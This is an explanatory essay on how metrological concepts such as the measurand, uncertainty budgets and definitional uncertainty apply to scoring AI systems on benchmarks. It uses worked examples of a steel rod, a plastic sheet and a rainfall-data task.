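# Specifying the measurand and definitional uncertainty in AI capability evaluation

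## What are a measurand, a benchmark and a harness?

In metrology, the science of measurement, the *measurand* is the quantity that someone intends to measure, such as the length of a certain steel rod at 20 °C. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems give a system a fixed set of tasks and publish the share of correct answers as a score. Readers take the score for a measure of what the system can do. Before anyone can judge whether it is, someone has to state which quantity the score is a value of. Metrologists have long made such statements about lengths, voltages and concentrations.

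Much of their vocabulary comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), through which eight international organisations, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, agree on terms and methods. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2008), or VIM, defines the terms. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) explains how to state uncertainty. Metrologists call it the GUM, after the words "Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement" in its subtitle. The 2008 VIM is the third edition. A draft of the fourth, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), was open for voting from April to July 2026.

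### The length of a rod

A steel rod about a metre long is an object. Its length is a quantity, as are its mass and electrical resistance. When an engineer closes a gauge on the rod, the number on the dial is a reading, which the VIM calls an *indication*. The engineer then reports a result, usually one value for the measurand and a statement of that value's uncertainty.

According to JCGM, specifying a measurand requires knowing the kind of quantity and the state of the thing that carries it. When precision matters, "the length of the rod" is incomplete because steel expands as it warms. An engineer might therefore write "the length of this rod at 20 °C". If the workshop is at 23 °C, the rod on the bench is slightly longer than the length the engineer wants to know.

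JCGM uses this case to explain its definition of the measurand, "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition of the VIM had "quantity subject to measurement", which would mean the rod's length at 23 °C. A 2014 annotation to the online entry, JCGM's *2.3 measurand*, gives the reason for the change. Distinguishing the quantity actually measured from the quantity intended often makes it possible to correct from the first to the second. Measuring can also make the two quantities differ. A voltmeter draws a little current from a battery, which lowers the voltage between its terminals, and the engineer has to calculate what the voltage would have been with no meter attached.

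The correction needs a formula. A *measurement model* is the mathematical relation among all the quantities known to play a part in a measurement, and for the rod it is short:

L₂₀ = L / (1 + α(t − 20 °C))

Here L₂₀ is the measurand, L is the length at the workshop's temperature, t is that temperature, and α is the fraction by which the steel lengthens per degree. Suppose α is 12 millionths, t is 23 °C, and five readings of L are 1000.042, 1000.039, 1000.041, 1000.043 and 1000.040 mm. Their average is 1000.041 mm. Subtracting 0.036 mm, because the workshop is three degrees above 20 °C, gives 1000.005 mm for L₂₀.

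The five readings differ although nobody touched the rod in between. In the GUM, JCGM puts such scatter down to *influence quantities* that the engineer did not hold completely constant. An influence quantity is something other than the measurand that affects the result. The temperature of the gauge is an example: a warm gauge has itself expanded, and it reads short. (Metrologists disagree over whether the temperature of the rod belongs under the same heading.)

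Scatter like this gives one way to quantify the remaining doubt. A *standard uncertainty* is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. For an average of n independent readings, it is the standard deviation of the readings divided by the square root of n. The five readings above have a standard deviation of about 0.0016 mm, so their average has a standard uncertainty of about 0.0007 mm. If the thermometer and the value of α were exact, the engineer could report 1000.005 mm with a standard uncertainty of 0.0007 mm.

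Corrections are never quite exact. A thermometer that reads a tenth of a degree too high makes every corrected length 0.0012 mm too small, and taking five hundred readings instead of five would not reveal the error. Metrologists therefore include more than the spread of repeated readings in uncertainty. The VIM defines uncertainty as a number that characterises the dispersion of the values attributed to the measurand. A plainer wording has been considered for the fourth edition: "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), two thirds of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar favoured it, though half of the respondents also wanted more justification, and the committee's draft kept the older definition.

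The more accurate a measurement needs to be, the more detail an engineer must include in the description of the measurand. JCGM asks for a stated temperature and air pressure when the length of a steel bar of about a metre is measured to a thousandth of a millimetre. "The length of the bar" is enough if the measurement only needs to be accurate to a millimetre.

### One benchmark task from start to finish

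JCGM's working group on the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025. The conclusions JCGM recorded include the need for AI terminology that both metrologists and the AI community recognise. The two fields still use separate terms, so the AI terms need to be defined, as the rod did.

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, a benchmark might have 200 tasks about tables of data. One task comes with a file of daily rainfall at a weather station and asks which month of the year was the wettest and how many millimetres fell in it. The stored correct answer is August, with 143.2 mm. The rain gauge failed on two days in August, and the file has −99 in place of each missing measurement. Anyone who adds up the column without noticing this gets −54.8 mm for August and names July, with 121.0 mm. The task would have been easier if it explained the −99, but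 its writers chose to leave that out.

Next, an evaluator turns the task into a *prompt*, the text that the model under test receives. The evaluator may add to the task's own words an instruction to put the answer on the last line, a worked example of a similar problem, or advice to check the data for gaps before calculating. That advice alone might determine the outcome here, and the benchmark's 200 questions don't specify whether to include it.

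The prompt goes to a language model, a program that developers have trained on a great deal of text and that continues whatever text it receives. It does so one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a number z for every token it knows, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose the model is partway through writing a small program to add up the rainfall, and only two next tokens are likely. One begins a line that discards negative values, and the other begins the sum. If the first has a probability of 75% at a temperature of 1, it has 90% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 63% at a temperature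 of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%. The evaluator chooses the temperature, either by setting it or by accepting the value set by the model's supplier.

The model only produces text, so it cannot open the rainfall file or run the program it has written. The software around the model, called the *harness* or *scaffold*, does these jobs. It builds the model's input, runs its tools, manages its memory and determines when to stop. When the model's output contains a request to run a program, the harness runs it, adds what the program printed to the text so far, and passes all of it back to the model, which continues from there. This cycle may happen once or a hundred times. The trained model apart from any harness is called the *bare model*.

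Small decisions in the design of a harness can affect whether a model corrects its mistakes. Suppose the model's program skipped the check for negative values and printed twelve monthly rainfall totals, including −54.8 mm for a month after May. If the harness returns all twelve lines, the model sees the negative total, which is a strong hint that something went wrong, and may well repair its program. If the harness returns only the first five lines to save space, the model doesn't see that total and has much less evidence of the error.

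Repairs also use tokens. Evaluators normally set a *token budget*, a cap on how much text the model may read and write on one task, and often a time limit on each program. If the budget runs out during a repair, the run ends without an answer, and the evaluators have to decide whether to count it as wrong or repeat it with a larger budget.

Suppose the model's answer is "Aug., 143 mm". The *scorer*, the program or person that applies the benchmark's rule, compares it with the stored "August, 143.2". A scorer that requires an exact match marks the answer wrong, while one that accepts abbreviations and rounding to the nearest millimetre marks it right. Some evaluators use a second language model as the scorer, with its own prompt and temperature.

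Because the model samples tokens at random, a second run on the same task may end differently. Suppose the evaluator runs the task five times and the answers are right, wrong, right, right, wrong. An *aggregation rule* turns these answers into one score for the task. The same five answers score 0.6 if the rule takes the average, 1 if it takes a majority vote or requires only one success, and 0 if it requires success every time.

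Finally, the evaluator averages the results over the tasks. If the evaluator runs each task once and 130 of the 200 runs are correct, the score is 65%. Even this step involves a choice, because the evaluator could have given the harder tasks more weight.

The 65% is best treated as a reading. To turn it into something like the engineer's result, the evaluator would have to add an uncertainty. If the 200 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 / 200, or about 3.4 percentage points. That figure covers random variation in which tasks were drawn and which tokens the model sampled. It does not cover the effects of the advice in the prompt, the five-line limit or the strictness of the scorer, because all three were the same in every run. As with the faulty thermometer, more runs would not reveal these effects.

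### Two evaluators, two numbers

A second evaluator tests the same model on the same 200 tasks. She lets the harness pass back everything a program prints, makes five runs per task, takes the majority answer and accepts rounding. The model gets 156 tasks right, a score of 78%, compared with the 65% found by the first evaluator. Both evaluators keep careful records and carry out their plans without mistakes.

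JCGM's VIM counts two results as compatible when they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference, and it treats compatibility as the criterion for whether they refer to the same measurand. If the two evaluations were independent, that uncertainty would be about 4.5 points. It is probably smaller, because both used the same tasks and the luck in the choice of tasks largely cancels out. The 13-point gap is nearly three times 4.5, so the scores are not compatible if the multiple is two, a common choice.

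When results fail the test, JCGM says that either somebody measured incorrectly, for instance by underestimating the uncertainty, or the measured quantity changed between the measurements. With the rod it is easy to see which applies. An engineer who reports 1000.041 mm and one who reports 1000.005 mm can both be right if the first means the length at 23 °C and the second the length at 20 °C, and the formula with α in it converts one figure into the other. The two evaluators have no such formula for converting a score under a five-line limit into one with full output, or a score from one run into one from a majority of five. They also have no agreed reference condition, like 20 °C for the rod, that would make one set-up the proper one and the other a departure from it.

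Two honest evaluators who make different choices and get different numbers may have meant to measure the same quantity or different ones. If they meant the same quantity, at least one number is off by more than its stated uncertainty allows, and the remedy is to find the mistake or state a larger uncertainty. If they meant different quantities, both numbers can be correct, each with its own description, but ranking them in one column is like comparing the length of one rod at 23 °C with the length of another at 20 °C.

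## What is definitional uncertainty, and how does it enter an uncertainty budget?

Two laboratories can get different results for what they believe is the same quantity because their shared description of it fits more than one value. Annex D of the GUM (JCGM, 2008) lists inadequate specification of the measurand as a cause of such discrepancies. The two evaluators who scored the same model at 65% and 78% had this problem if both meant "the model's score on these 200 tasks", since that phrase fits runs with either shortened or full output. Metrologists quantify the uncertainty that comes from an imprecise description. They call it *definitional uncertainty* and list it in the *uncertainty budget*, a table of the components of a result's uncertainty and how they combine.

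### Why no description is complete

Specifying a measurand means describing it, because its value is what the measurement has to find. JCGM points out that a complete description would need an infinite amount of information, so every real description leaves some room for interpretation.

One of JCGM's examples is the speed of sound in dry air. The description gives the proportions of four gases, down to 0.035% carbon dioxide, and specifies a temperature of 273.15 K and a pressure of 101,325 Pa. It also implicitly assumes that the sound travels as plane waves of infinite extent and vanishingly small amplitude. No laboratory can produce such waves, so a physicist who wants a very accurate value has to work out how much diffraction and the loudness of the sound changed the result. Other descriptions fall short because their writers wrongly assumed that some condition had a negligible effect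 and left it out.

### The thickness of a sheet

JCGM's main example of a measurand is the thickness of a sheet of material at a stated temperature. An engineer brings the sheet close to that temperature and measures one spot with a micrometer, a screw gauge that reads to thousandths of a millimetre. The micrometer responds to the thickness at that spot, at the sheet's actual temperature and under pressure from the jaws. JCGM calls this thickness the *realized quantity*, meaning the quantity actually present during the measurement, which may only approximate the measurand.

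The engineer then corrects the reading to the conditions in the description. Suppose the sheet is plastic and the micrometer shows 2.003 mm. The calibration curve shows that the micrometer reads 2 µm (micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre) too high at this thickness. The jaws squeeze the sheet by 1 µm, and the sheet is a few degrees too warm, which thickens it by less than half a µm. The corrected thickness is about 2.002 mm.

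This is a good estimate of a value that satisfies the description. But the engineer would have found a different thickness on another part of the sheet, and that value would satisfy it equally well because the description doesn't specify where to measure. JCGM concludes that the thickness itself has an uncertainty, which the engineer can evaluate by measuring at different places. JCGM calls this "intrinsic" uncertainty in the GUM and holds that every measurand has some.

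Luca Mari, a metrologist who works on the VIM, turns the example into a commercial dispute in *Definitional Uncertainty* (Mari, 2016). A supplier measures a sheet's thickness and ships the sheet to a customer, who reports a different thickness. Both have ideal micrometers. The sheet may have changed in transit, or they may have measured it at different spots, in which case neither made a mistake.

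The JCGM's VIM defines definitional uncertainty as the "component of measurement uncertainty resulting from the finite amount of detail" in a measurand's definition. According to its notes, this is the practical minimum uncertainty achievable in any measurement of that measurand, and any change in the descriptive detail leads to another definitional uncertainty. "The thickness of the sheet" and "the thickness at the centre of the sheet" therefore have different definitional uncertainties, even for the same sheet.

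Mari describes the distinction as one between uncertainty of *address* and uncertainty of *value*. "The height of someone in this room is 1.80 m" gives an exact value but an uncertain address, because it doesn't identify the person. Stating that a named person's height is between 1.75 and 1.85 m gives an exact address but an uncertain value.

### Why a better micrometer does not remove it

If the engineer takes three readings at one spot and gets 2.003, 2.002 and 2.004 mm, the differences are random variation, like the scatter in the rod's readings, and averaging reduces their effect. A micrometer that always reads 2 µm too high has a systematic error, like the faulty thermometer. Checking it against a block of known thickness will reveal the error, and a correction removes most of it.

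The variation from spot to spot remains even when the instrument makes no error. Two perfect micrometers could show 2.010 mm near one edge and 1.990 mm near another, and both readings would be right. JCGM's list of possible sources of error in the measured thickness covers differences between repeated readings of the same realized quantity, imperfect calibration, imperfect measurement of temperature and pressure, and incomplete knowledge of the effects of temperature, pressure and humidity, but not the choice of spot.

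In the data, though, this variation can look like either systematic or random error. If one laboratory always measures at the centre of the sheet and another always near the edge, each gets repeatable readings, and the steady difference between them looks like a systematic error in one of the instruments. If an engineer measures at a new spot each time, the variation looks like random scatter. Averaging appears to remove the scatter, but it also changes the measurand, because the mean of many spots approaches the average thickness of the sheet. That quantity is defined more exactly than "the thickness of the sheet", but it may not be the one the customer asked about.

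### Combining the components

To combine the entries in a budget, metrologists use the *law of propagation of uncertainty*. Let y = f(x₁, …, x_N) be the measurement model, which gives the measurand y in terms of the input quantities x. Let u(xᵢ) be the standard uncertainty of an input, and r(xᵢ, xⱼ) the correlation between two inputs, a number from −1 to 1. Then:

u²(y) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂xⱼ) u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

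The GUM's derivation starts with a small error δᵢ in each input. Together, these errors make y wrong by about Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)δᵢ, where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the change in y per unit change in xᵢ. Squaring this sum gives a squared term for each input and a cross term for each pair. Averaged over all the errors that might have occurred, δᵢ² becomes u²(xᵢ) and δᵢδⱼ becomes u(xᵢ)u(xⱼ)r(xᵢ, xⱼ), which gives the formula. If the inputs are independent, every r is zero and only the squared terms remain.

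The length of the previous section's steel rod at 20 °C had a standard uncertainty of 0.0007 mm, assuming an exact thermometer. Suppose the thermometer instead has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 °C. The derivative of the calculated length with respect to temperature is 0.012 mm per degree, so the thermometer contributes 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.0012 mm. The combined standard uncertainty is the square root of 0.0007² + 0.0012², or about 0.0014 mm, twice the earlier figure.

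The law is an approximation because it treats f as a straight line over the range of likely errors. JCGM found an inconsistency in how the GUM deals with models too curved for this, and in December 2025 it sent out an amendment for final comment. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a new introduction to the GUM, gives the *Monte Carlo* method as an alternative to the law. In this method, a computer draws many random values for the inputs and calculates y for each draw.

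For the sheet, the model expresses the thickness at a spot as the sheet's average thickness plus that spot's departure from the average. Suppose an engineer has measured the whole sheet and found an average of 2.000 mm, with a standard deviation of 8 µm between spots. The micrometer has a standard uncertainty of 3 µm, nearly all of it from calibration. If the description names no spot, the best estimate of the departure is zero, with a standard uncertainty of 8 µm. Because the model is a sum, all the derivatives are 1, and the total standard uncertainty is √(8² + 3²) = √73, or about 8.5 µm.

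| Description of the measurand | From the choice of spot (µm) | From the micrometer (µm) | Total (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the sheet | 8 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Thickness of the sheet | 8 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Thickness at a marked spot | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Thickness at a marked spot | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A micrometer three times as good improves the first result by less than half a µm, and a perfect one would still leave 8 µm. Adding four words to the description takes the total from 8.5 to 3 µm at no cost in equipment. Only then is the better micrometer worth buying, since it brings the total down to 1 µm. (The zeros in the table are rounded. A micrometer's jaws cover a small area, and the sheet's thickness varies a little within it.)

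The extra words also limit how the result can be used. A customer who wants to slide the sheet into a slot needs to know how thick it is at its thickest point, so the thickness at one marked spot is of little help. Mari gives the extreme case of a measurand defined as whatever quantity the instrument happens to interact with, in whatever state the world is in. That definition is simple but provides almost no useful information.

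It is not settled whether the 8 µm belongs in the sum. Mari asked in 2016 whether uncertainty of address should go into the budget and propagate like the rest, or whether it is a lower limit that stands outside the budget. JCGM defines it as a component and, in Annex D, adds its variance to the others. That works well when people pick a spot without regard to its thickness, but badly when a customer always measures near an edge where the sheet is thin, because the disagreement is then always in the same direction. Giving the component its own row at least lets a reader take it out again, and someone drawing up a budget for an AI score can do the same.

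### Estimating the component, and leaving it out

Few engineers measure a whole sheet. JCGM's procedure is to realize the measurand several times, with the same method and instruments, and calculate the variance of the results. If readings at five spots are 2.010, 1.990, 2.004, 1.994 and 2.002 mm, for example, their standard deviation is 8 µm.

The micrometer's calibration error does not affect this estimate because it is the same in every reading. The calibration errors of any two readings have a correlation of 1. For the difference between two readings, one derivative is 1 and the other is −1, so the law of propagation of uncertainty gives a calibration variance of 3² + 3² − 2 × 3 × 3 = 0. A badly calibrated micrometer can therefore measure the spread between spots about as well as a good one if its readings are repeatable.

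If the thicknesses follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation calculated from only five spots is uncertain by about a third. If the engineer wants the average thickness of the sheet, the mean of the five spots has a standard uncertainty from sampling of 8/√5, or 3.6 µm. Combining this with the micrometer's 3 µm gives 4.7 µm, and measuring at more spots would bring the total down towards 3 µm.

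An engineer who cannot measure at several spots can use other information, which the GUM calls a *Type B* evaluation. If the maker guarantees the thickness to within 14 µm either way and gives no reason to prefer one value in that range over another, the standard deviation is 14/√3, again about 8 µm. Mari asked whether anyone can reliably quantify a component that comes from missing information, or whether the result is an "uncertain uncertainty". His question is fair, because an estimate covers only the conditions that somebody has thought to vary. The engineer thought of measuring at different spots, but JCGM notes that the description also omits humidity, air pressure, how the sheet is supported and which way up it is.

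JCGM advises describing the measurand in enough detail to make the definitional component negligible next to the accuracy required, though it admits that this is not always practicable. Because components combine as the root sum of squares, one that is a third the size of the rest can usually be left out. If the definition contributes 1 µm and everything else 3 µm, the total is √10, or about 3.2 µm, only 5% more than 3 µm. If the customer needs the thickness only to a tenth of a millimetre, even the full 8.5 µm is acceptable.

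However, JCGM warns in its 2023 introduction that omitting a source that contributes meaningfully can make results incompatible and lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets its specification. If the supplier and the customer each state an uncertainty of 3 µm but measure at spots whose thicknesses differ by 20 µm, the gap is nearly five times the standard uncertainty of the difference between their results, and each has grounds to accuse the other of carelessness.

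### The dispute over "the true value"

In the same introduction, JCGM describes measurement uncertainty as the doubt about "the true value of the measurand" that remains after a measurement. Possolo, in *Measurement uncertainty redefined* (2025), traces this wording to a guide he wrote in 2015 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US metrology institute.

Six members of the JCGM group that maintains the VIM have objected to the definition in their own names. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) argue in *What is measurement uncertainty?* that "the true value" assumes there is exactly one, so the definition applies only to measurands with zero definitional uncertainty. Most everyday measurands have some definitional uncertainty. The sheet, for example, has no single thickness for the engineer to be in doubt about. The VIM's present definition refers to the dispersion of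 the values attributed to a measurand, so it allows for many values.

Mari and colleagues also object that the new wording turns uncertainty from a mathematical entity into a state of mind, and they ask whether metrologists would want to write their budgets as lists of doubts. They object to tying uncertainty to a true value that is generally unknown. They agree that the present definition is too narrow, because a single number cannot describe the uncertainty of a result with several components. They propose widening it, for instance to a "mathematical entity conveying information concerning the doubt about the validity of the measured value".

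Walter Bich, who leads JCGM's group on the GUM, had defended the wording at a webinar five months earlier. In *Measurement uncertainty* (Bich, 2025), he argues that the present definition is too easily confused with that of standard uncertainty, and that the new one also covers categorical results, including classifications made by AI systems. Laboratories would still calculate the same standard deviations and intervals. He acknowledges that the uniqueness of the true value is controversial, but he wants to keep it because the treatment of data rests on estimation theory, which assumes a single value.

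For cases like the sheet, Bich cites the GUM's scope statement. If a phenomenon can be represented only by a distribution of values, the measurands are the quantities that describe that distribution. An engineer who followed this would report two measurands, the sheet's average thickness and the standard deviation of thickness between spots, each with a single value.

This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. JCGM argues in Annex D that no description is complete, and "average thickness" still does not specify the humidity or how close to the edge the average extends. Replacing one loosely defined measurand with two tighter ones reduces the definitional uncertainty, perhaps to a negligible level, but never to zero. Bich's approach is sound when the remaining uncertainty is negligible, but it fails when someone has to report on a loosely described quantity and cannot tighten the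 description, which is the case Mari and colleagues have in mind.

However, their appeal to the GUM is weaker than it looks. Mari's own 2016 slides include a remark from the VIM's introduction that the GUM treats definitional uncertainty as negligible and the measurand as having an "essentially unique" value. The 2023 wording makes explicit an assumption that metrologists were already making in most of their calculations.

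The objection to unknowable values can also be answered. Von Clarmann, Compernolle and Hase argued in 2022 that a definition may refer to a value that nobody knows, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's page *Error or Uncertainty?*. Possolo (2021), who reviewed their manuscript, agreed that error and uncertainty are complementary ways of understanding doubt about the true value. Neither argument resolves the difficulty with the sheet, which is that it has many values. Kacker (2018) notes in *True value and uncertainty in measurement* that when a measurand has a range of true values, a statement that an interval contains the value with a probability of, say, 95% does not apply.

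The version of this wording proposed for the fourth edition of the VIM drops "true" as redundant. This does not answer the objection, because "the value" is still singular, and Bich stressed at the webinar that the definite article was deliberate. *Background to the JCGM webinar on the definition of Measurement Uncertainty*, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) prepared for the event, presented the wording as the consensus of both JCGM working groups. But according to the minutes of JCGM's January 2026 meeting, the groups had agreed on ten related entries and not on this one. A significant number of the VIM group's members also thought that the webinar had not presented all sides evenly, and some of them responded with the paper by Mari and colleagues.

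Because work on a fuller justification went slowly, the group kept the old definition in its draft by default. The draft also has an entry for definitional uncertainty, listed in ISO/IEC's table of contents as "definitional measurement uncertainty". If the member organisations accept the draft, JCGM will make only editorial changes before publication and hold substantive comments for a later edition, so the proposed wording would have to wait.

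Mari has also argued that we can keep true values without assuming that they exist independently of our models. In *Modeling measurement*, Mari and Giordani hold that a statement can be true of a model, and that the model can be more or less similar to the thing it represents. Uncertainty then covers both the value given to the quantity in the model and the fit between the model and the real object. In their example, someone who treats a sheet of paper as a rectangle and multiplies the lengths of two adjacent sides gets an area that is true of the rectangle. The paper is not exactly rectangular, so the uncertainty has to include the difference.

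Suppose the sheet is 210 mm wide, its left edge is 297.0 mm long and its right edge is 297.6 mm long. A person who treats the sheet as a rectangle and measures the left edge calculates an area of 62,370 mm², but the actual area is about 62,433 mm². The rectangle model includes only the uncertainty from reading the ruler. The 63 mm² difference comes from treating the sheet as a rectangle, and a finer ruler would not reduce it.

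## Does a capability have a value that a test can find?

A steel rod has a length whether or not anyone measures it, but it is less obvious that an AI system has an amount of "mathematical ability" in the same sense. Evaluators see only a system's answers to particular tasks under particular conditions, and they infer from these what it could do in other cases. Philosophers have analysed claims about what someone *can* do since the early twentieth century, and some now apply that work to AI.

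### Capabilities as dispositions

A *disposition* is a property defined by what something would do in certain circumstances. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because a hard enough blow would probably shatter it. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (2026) that AI systems' capabilities are dispositions too.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a language model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They reach this definition by asking what is wrong with testing the model on a single task. A single success may be luck, so the model has to succeed reliably over many tasks. A failure may come from the circumstances, since someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that ability in a badly lit room. Even reliable success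 can have the wrong cause, as in a 2019 study they cite, where a language model scored highly on a test of logical inference largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

Their full definition deals with all of these cases. A model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across tasks: whenever an attempt at X is the best explanation of the model's output, the output is a success. ("Attempt" is shorthand here, and they take no position on whether models really try to do things.)

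An evaluator can check whether a model attempted a task by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. In the rainfall task from the first section, the correct answer was August, with 143.2 mm. The answer should change if the evaluator edits the file so that October is the wettest month, but not if she only rewords the question. A model that had memorised "August, 143.2" would fail the first check. Harding and Sharadin would discard outputs that fail and judge the model on the rest. They admit that such checks don't settle every case, partly because it is hard to know how much rewording is enough to rule out memorisation.

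The background conditions include the prompt, the token sampling method, and the other software around the model. The description "the model's score on these 200 tasks" left these conditions unspecified when two evaluators got 65% and 78%. A full statement of a capability therefore has to specify the same things as a full definition of a measurand.

There is more than one way to specify the conditions of a measurement. An engineer could report a rod's length at 20 °C, its greatest length between 0 and 40 °C, or a formula for its length at each temperature. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability is like the greatest length, because the model has to succeed under only *some* set of conditions, so the definition concerns best performance. Just as the greatest length needs a temperature range, a claim about a model needs a range of prompts, settings and tools that the evaluator may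 try. Without one, an evaluator who has tried fifty prompts and failed can't conclude that the model lacks the ability, because the fifty-first might work. For a chatbot on a website, Harding and Sharadin suggest varying only the prompt, since the developer fixes everything else.

Their definition gives a yes or no rather than a number. It also doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as reliable, which they say depends on the capability. For a harmful capability, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

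Voudouris and colleagues quantify a disposition with a function, p(v | π, θ), which is the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the situation and the features θ of the system. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies the situation and records how the probability changes. The function is like the engineer's formula for length at each temperature.

Suppose a system multiplies two numbers correctly 99% of the time when each has two digits, 96% with three digits, 80% with four, 40% with five and 5% with six. The same system would have an expected score of 64% on a benchmark with equal shares of all five sizes, and 97.5% on one with equal shares of only the two smallest. Someone who knows the five rates can calculate the expected score on any mixture of these tasks, but nobody can recover the five rates from the 64% alone.

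Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark score to a temperature reading taken by someone with no theory of heat. The person dips eight indicators into a cup of tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a hand, and notes whether each one reacts. Five do, so the person reports "a temperature of 62.5%". Hotter tea would tend to get a higher figure, but the figure also depends on which indicators the person happened to have.

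### What it takes to get from a score to a quantity

The philosopher Eran Tal holds that measuring always requires a model of the measuring process. In *The Epistemology of Measurement*, which draws on case studies at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, he argues that measuring a physical quantity means estimating a parameter of an idealized model of that process. The measurer starts with the indication, which is the final state of the process, and infers what Tal calls the outcome, a range of values for the parameter. The model is idealized because it simplifies on purpose, and Tal (2013), in *A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement*, describes idealizations as intentional distortions of the instrument, the object and the environment. The rod's formula, for example, assumes that the whole rod is at one temperature and that steel expands by the same fraction with every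 degree.

On this view, 65% is an indication, and the quantity it indicates depends on the statistical model the evaluator adopts. The simplest model assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from a pool and that the system has one fixed probability of success on a task drawn from it. The 65% then estimates that probability and gives no information about any other pool.

A common alternative is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

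p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Here θ is a single number for the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and p is the probability of success. If every task has a difficulty of 0, a score of 65% implies an ability of about 0.62. A system with that ability should score about 41% on tasks with a difficulty of 1. Scores of 65% and 41% on the two sets would therefore agree, just as 1000.041 mm at 23 °C agrees with 1000.005 mm at 20 °C. Under the simplest model, the two scores are values of different quantities, so they can neither agree nor disagree.

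The outcome depends on an assumption that is left out when most scores are published. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues similarly and presents experiments in which reported performance depended strongly on the evaluator's modelling.

However, the parameters in a formula may not be real features of the system. Voudouris and colleagues object that AI evaluators usually estimate ability and difficulty together, from the same table of successes and failures. A task then counts as difficult only because many systems failed it, and the estimates for one system shift when the evaluator adds or removes others. (If the Rasch model fitted the data perfectly, only the zero point of the scale would move.) The rod's formula avoids this problem because engineers can measure temperature without using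 the rod. Voudouris and colleagues want evaluators to define task difficulty independently too, by something like the number of digits, before anyone tests a system.

### Vague concepts and open conditions

Multiplication is an easy case because people agree on what it is. Evaluators more often want to measure something like reasoning or safety, and social scientists have long had to turn such concepts into tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises a framework for AI evaluation that Wallach and colleagues proposed in 2025, based on social scientists' methods.

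Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a term. For example, a software engineer may use "mathematical ability" to mean accuracy in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may mean similarities to human thought. The *systematised concept* is one precise definition, chosen for a stated purpose. The *measurement instrument* is the test built to match this definition, and the *measurements* are its results. Wallach and colleagues hold that nobody can properly validate an instrument without a systematised concept to check it against.

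Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the designers of language-model benchmarks provide such a definition. They began with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024, drawn from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, checked against human judgements on 50 articles, reduced them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

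Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure and about 97 did not. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions, or about 166, to be contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. Together, the two groups make up 59% of the articles. Elsewhere, Bean and colleagues give 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks, which would make the problem larger. Benchmarks for "alignment", which covers concepts such as harmlessness, often had contested definitions.

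These percentages are approximate, partly because deciding whether a definition is contested takes judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even if the 59% figure were off by a sizeable amount, a large share of benchmarks would still lack an agreed underlying concept.

A benchmark can have a clear concept and still leave its measurand loosely defined. Everyone can agree on what "the share of these 200 questions about tables that the model answers correctly" means, but this description doesn't specify the prompt, the harness or the number of attempts. The thickness of a sheet is loosely defined in the same way if no one specifies where to measure it. An evaluator can estimate the definitional uncertainty by running the tasks under several permissible set-ups, getting perhaps 65%, 71%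 and 78%, and calculating the standard deviation. JCGM uses the same method for the sheet.

"Harmlessness" poses a different problem because people disagree about how to describe the quantity being measured. One evaluator might count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and another might ask people which of two replies they find less hurtful. If the results were a 90% refusal rate and a 55% preference rate, their standard deviation would be meaningless because they are not two values of one quantity. The GUM's method requires a set of values that all satisfy one description.

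The line between the two problems is not always clear. Whether a model may use a calculator looks like a test condition, but someone might say that arithmetic with a calculator isn't arithmetic ability. An evaluator can also turn the second problem into the first by choosing a definition. If she defines harmlessness as refusing the requests on a certain list, only the test conditions remain open. This quantity can be measured, but it may not be useful to people who meant something else by "harmlessness".

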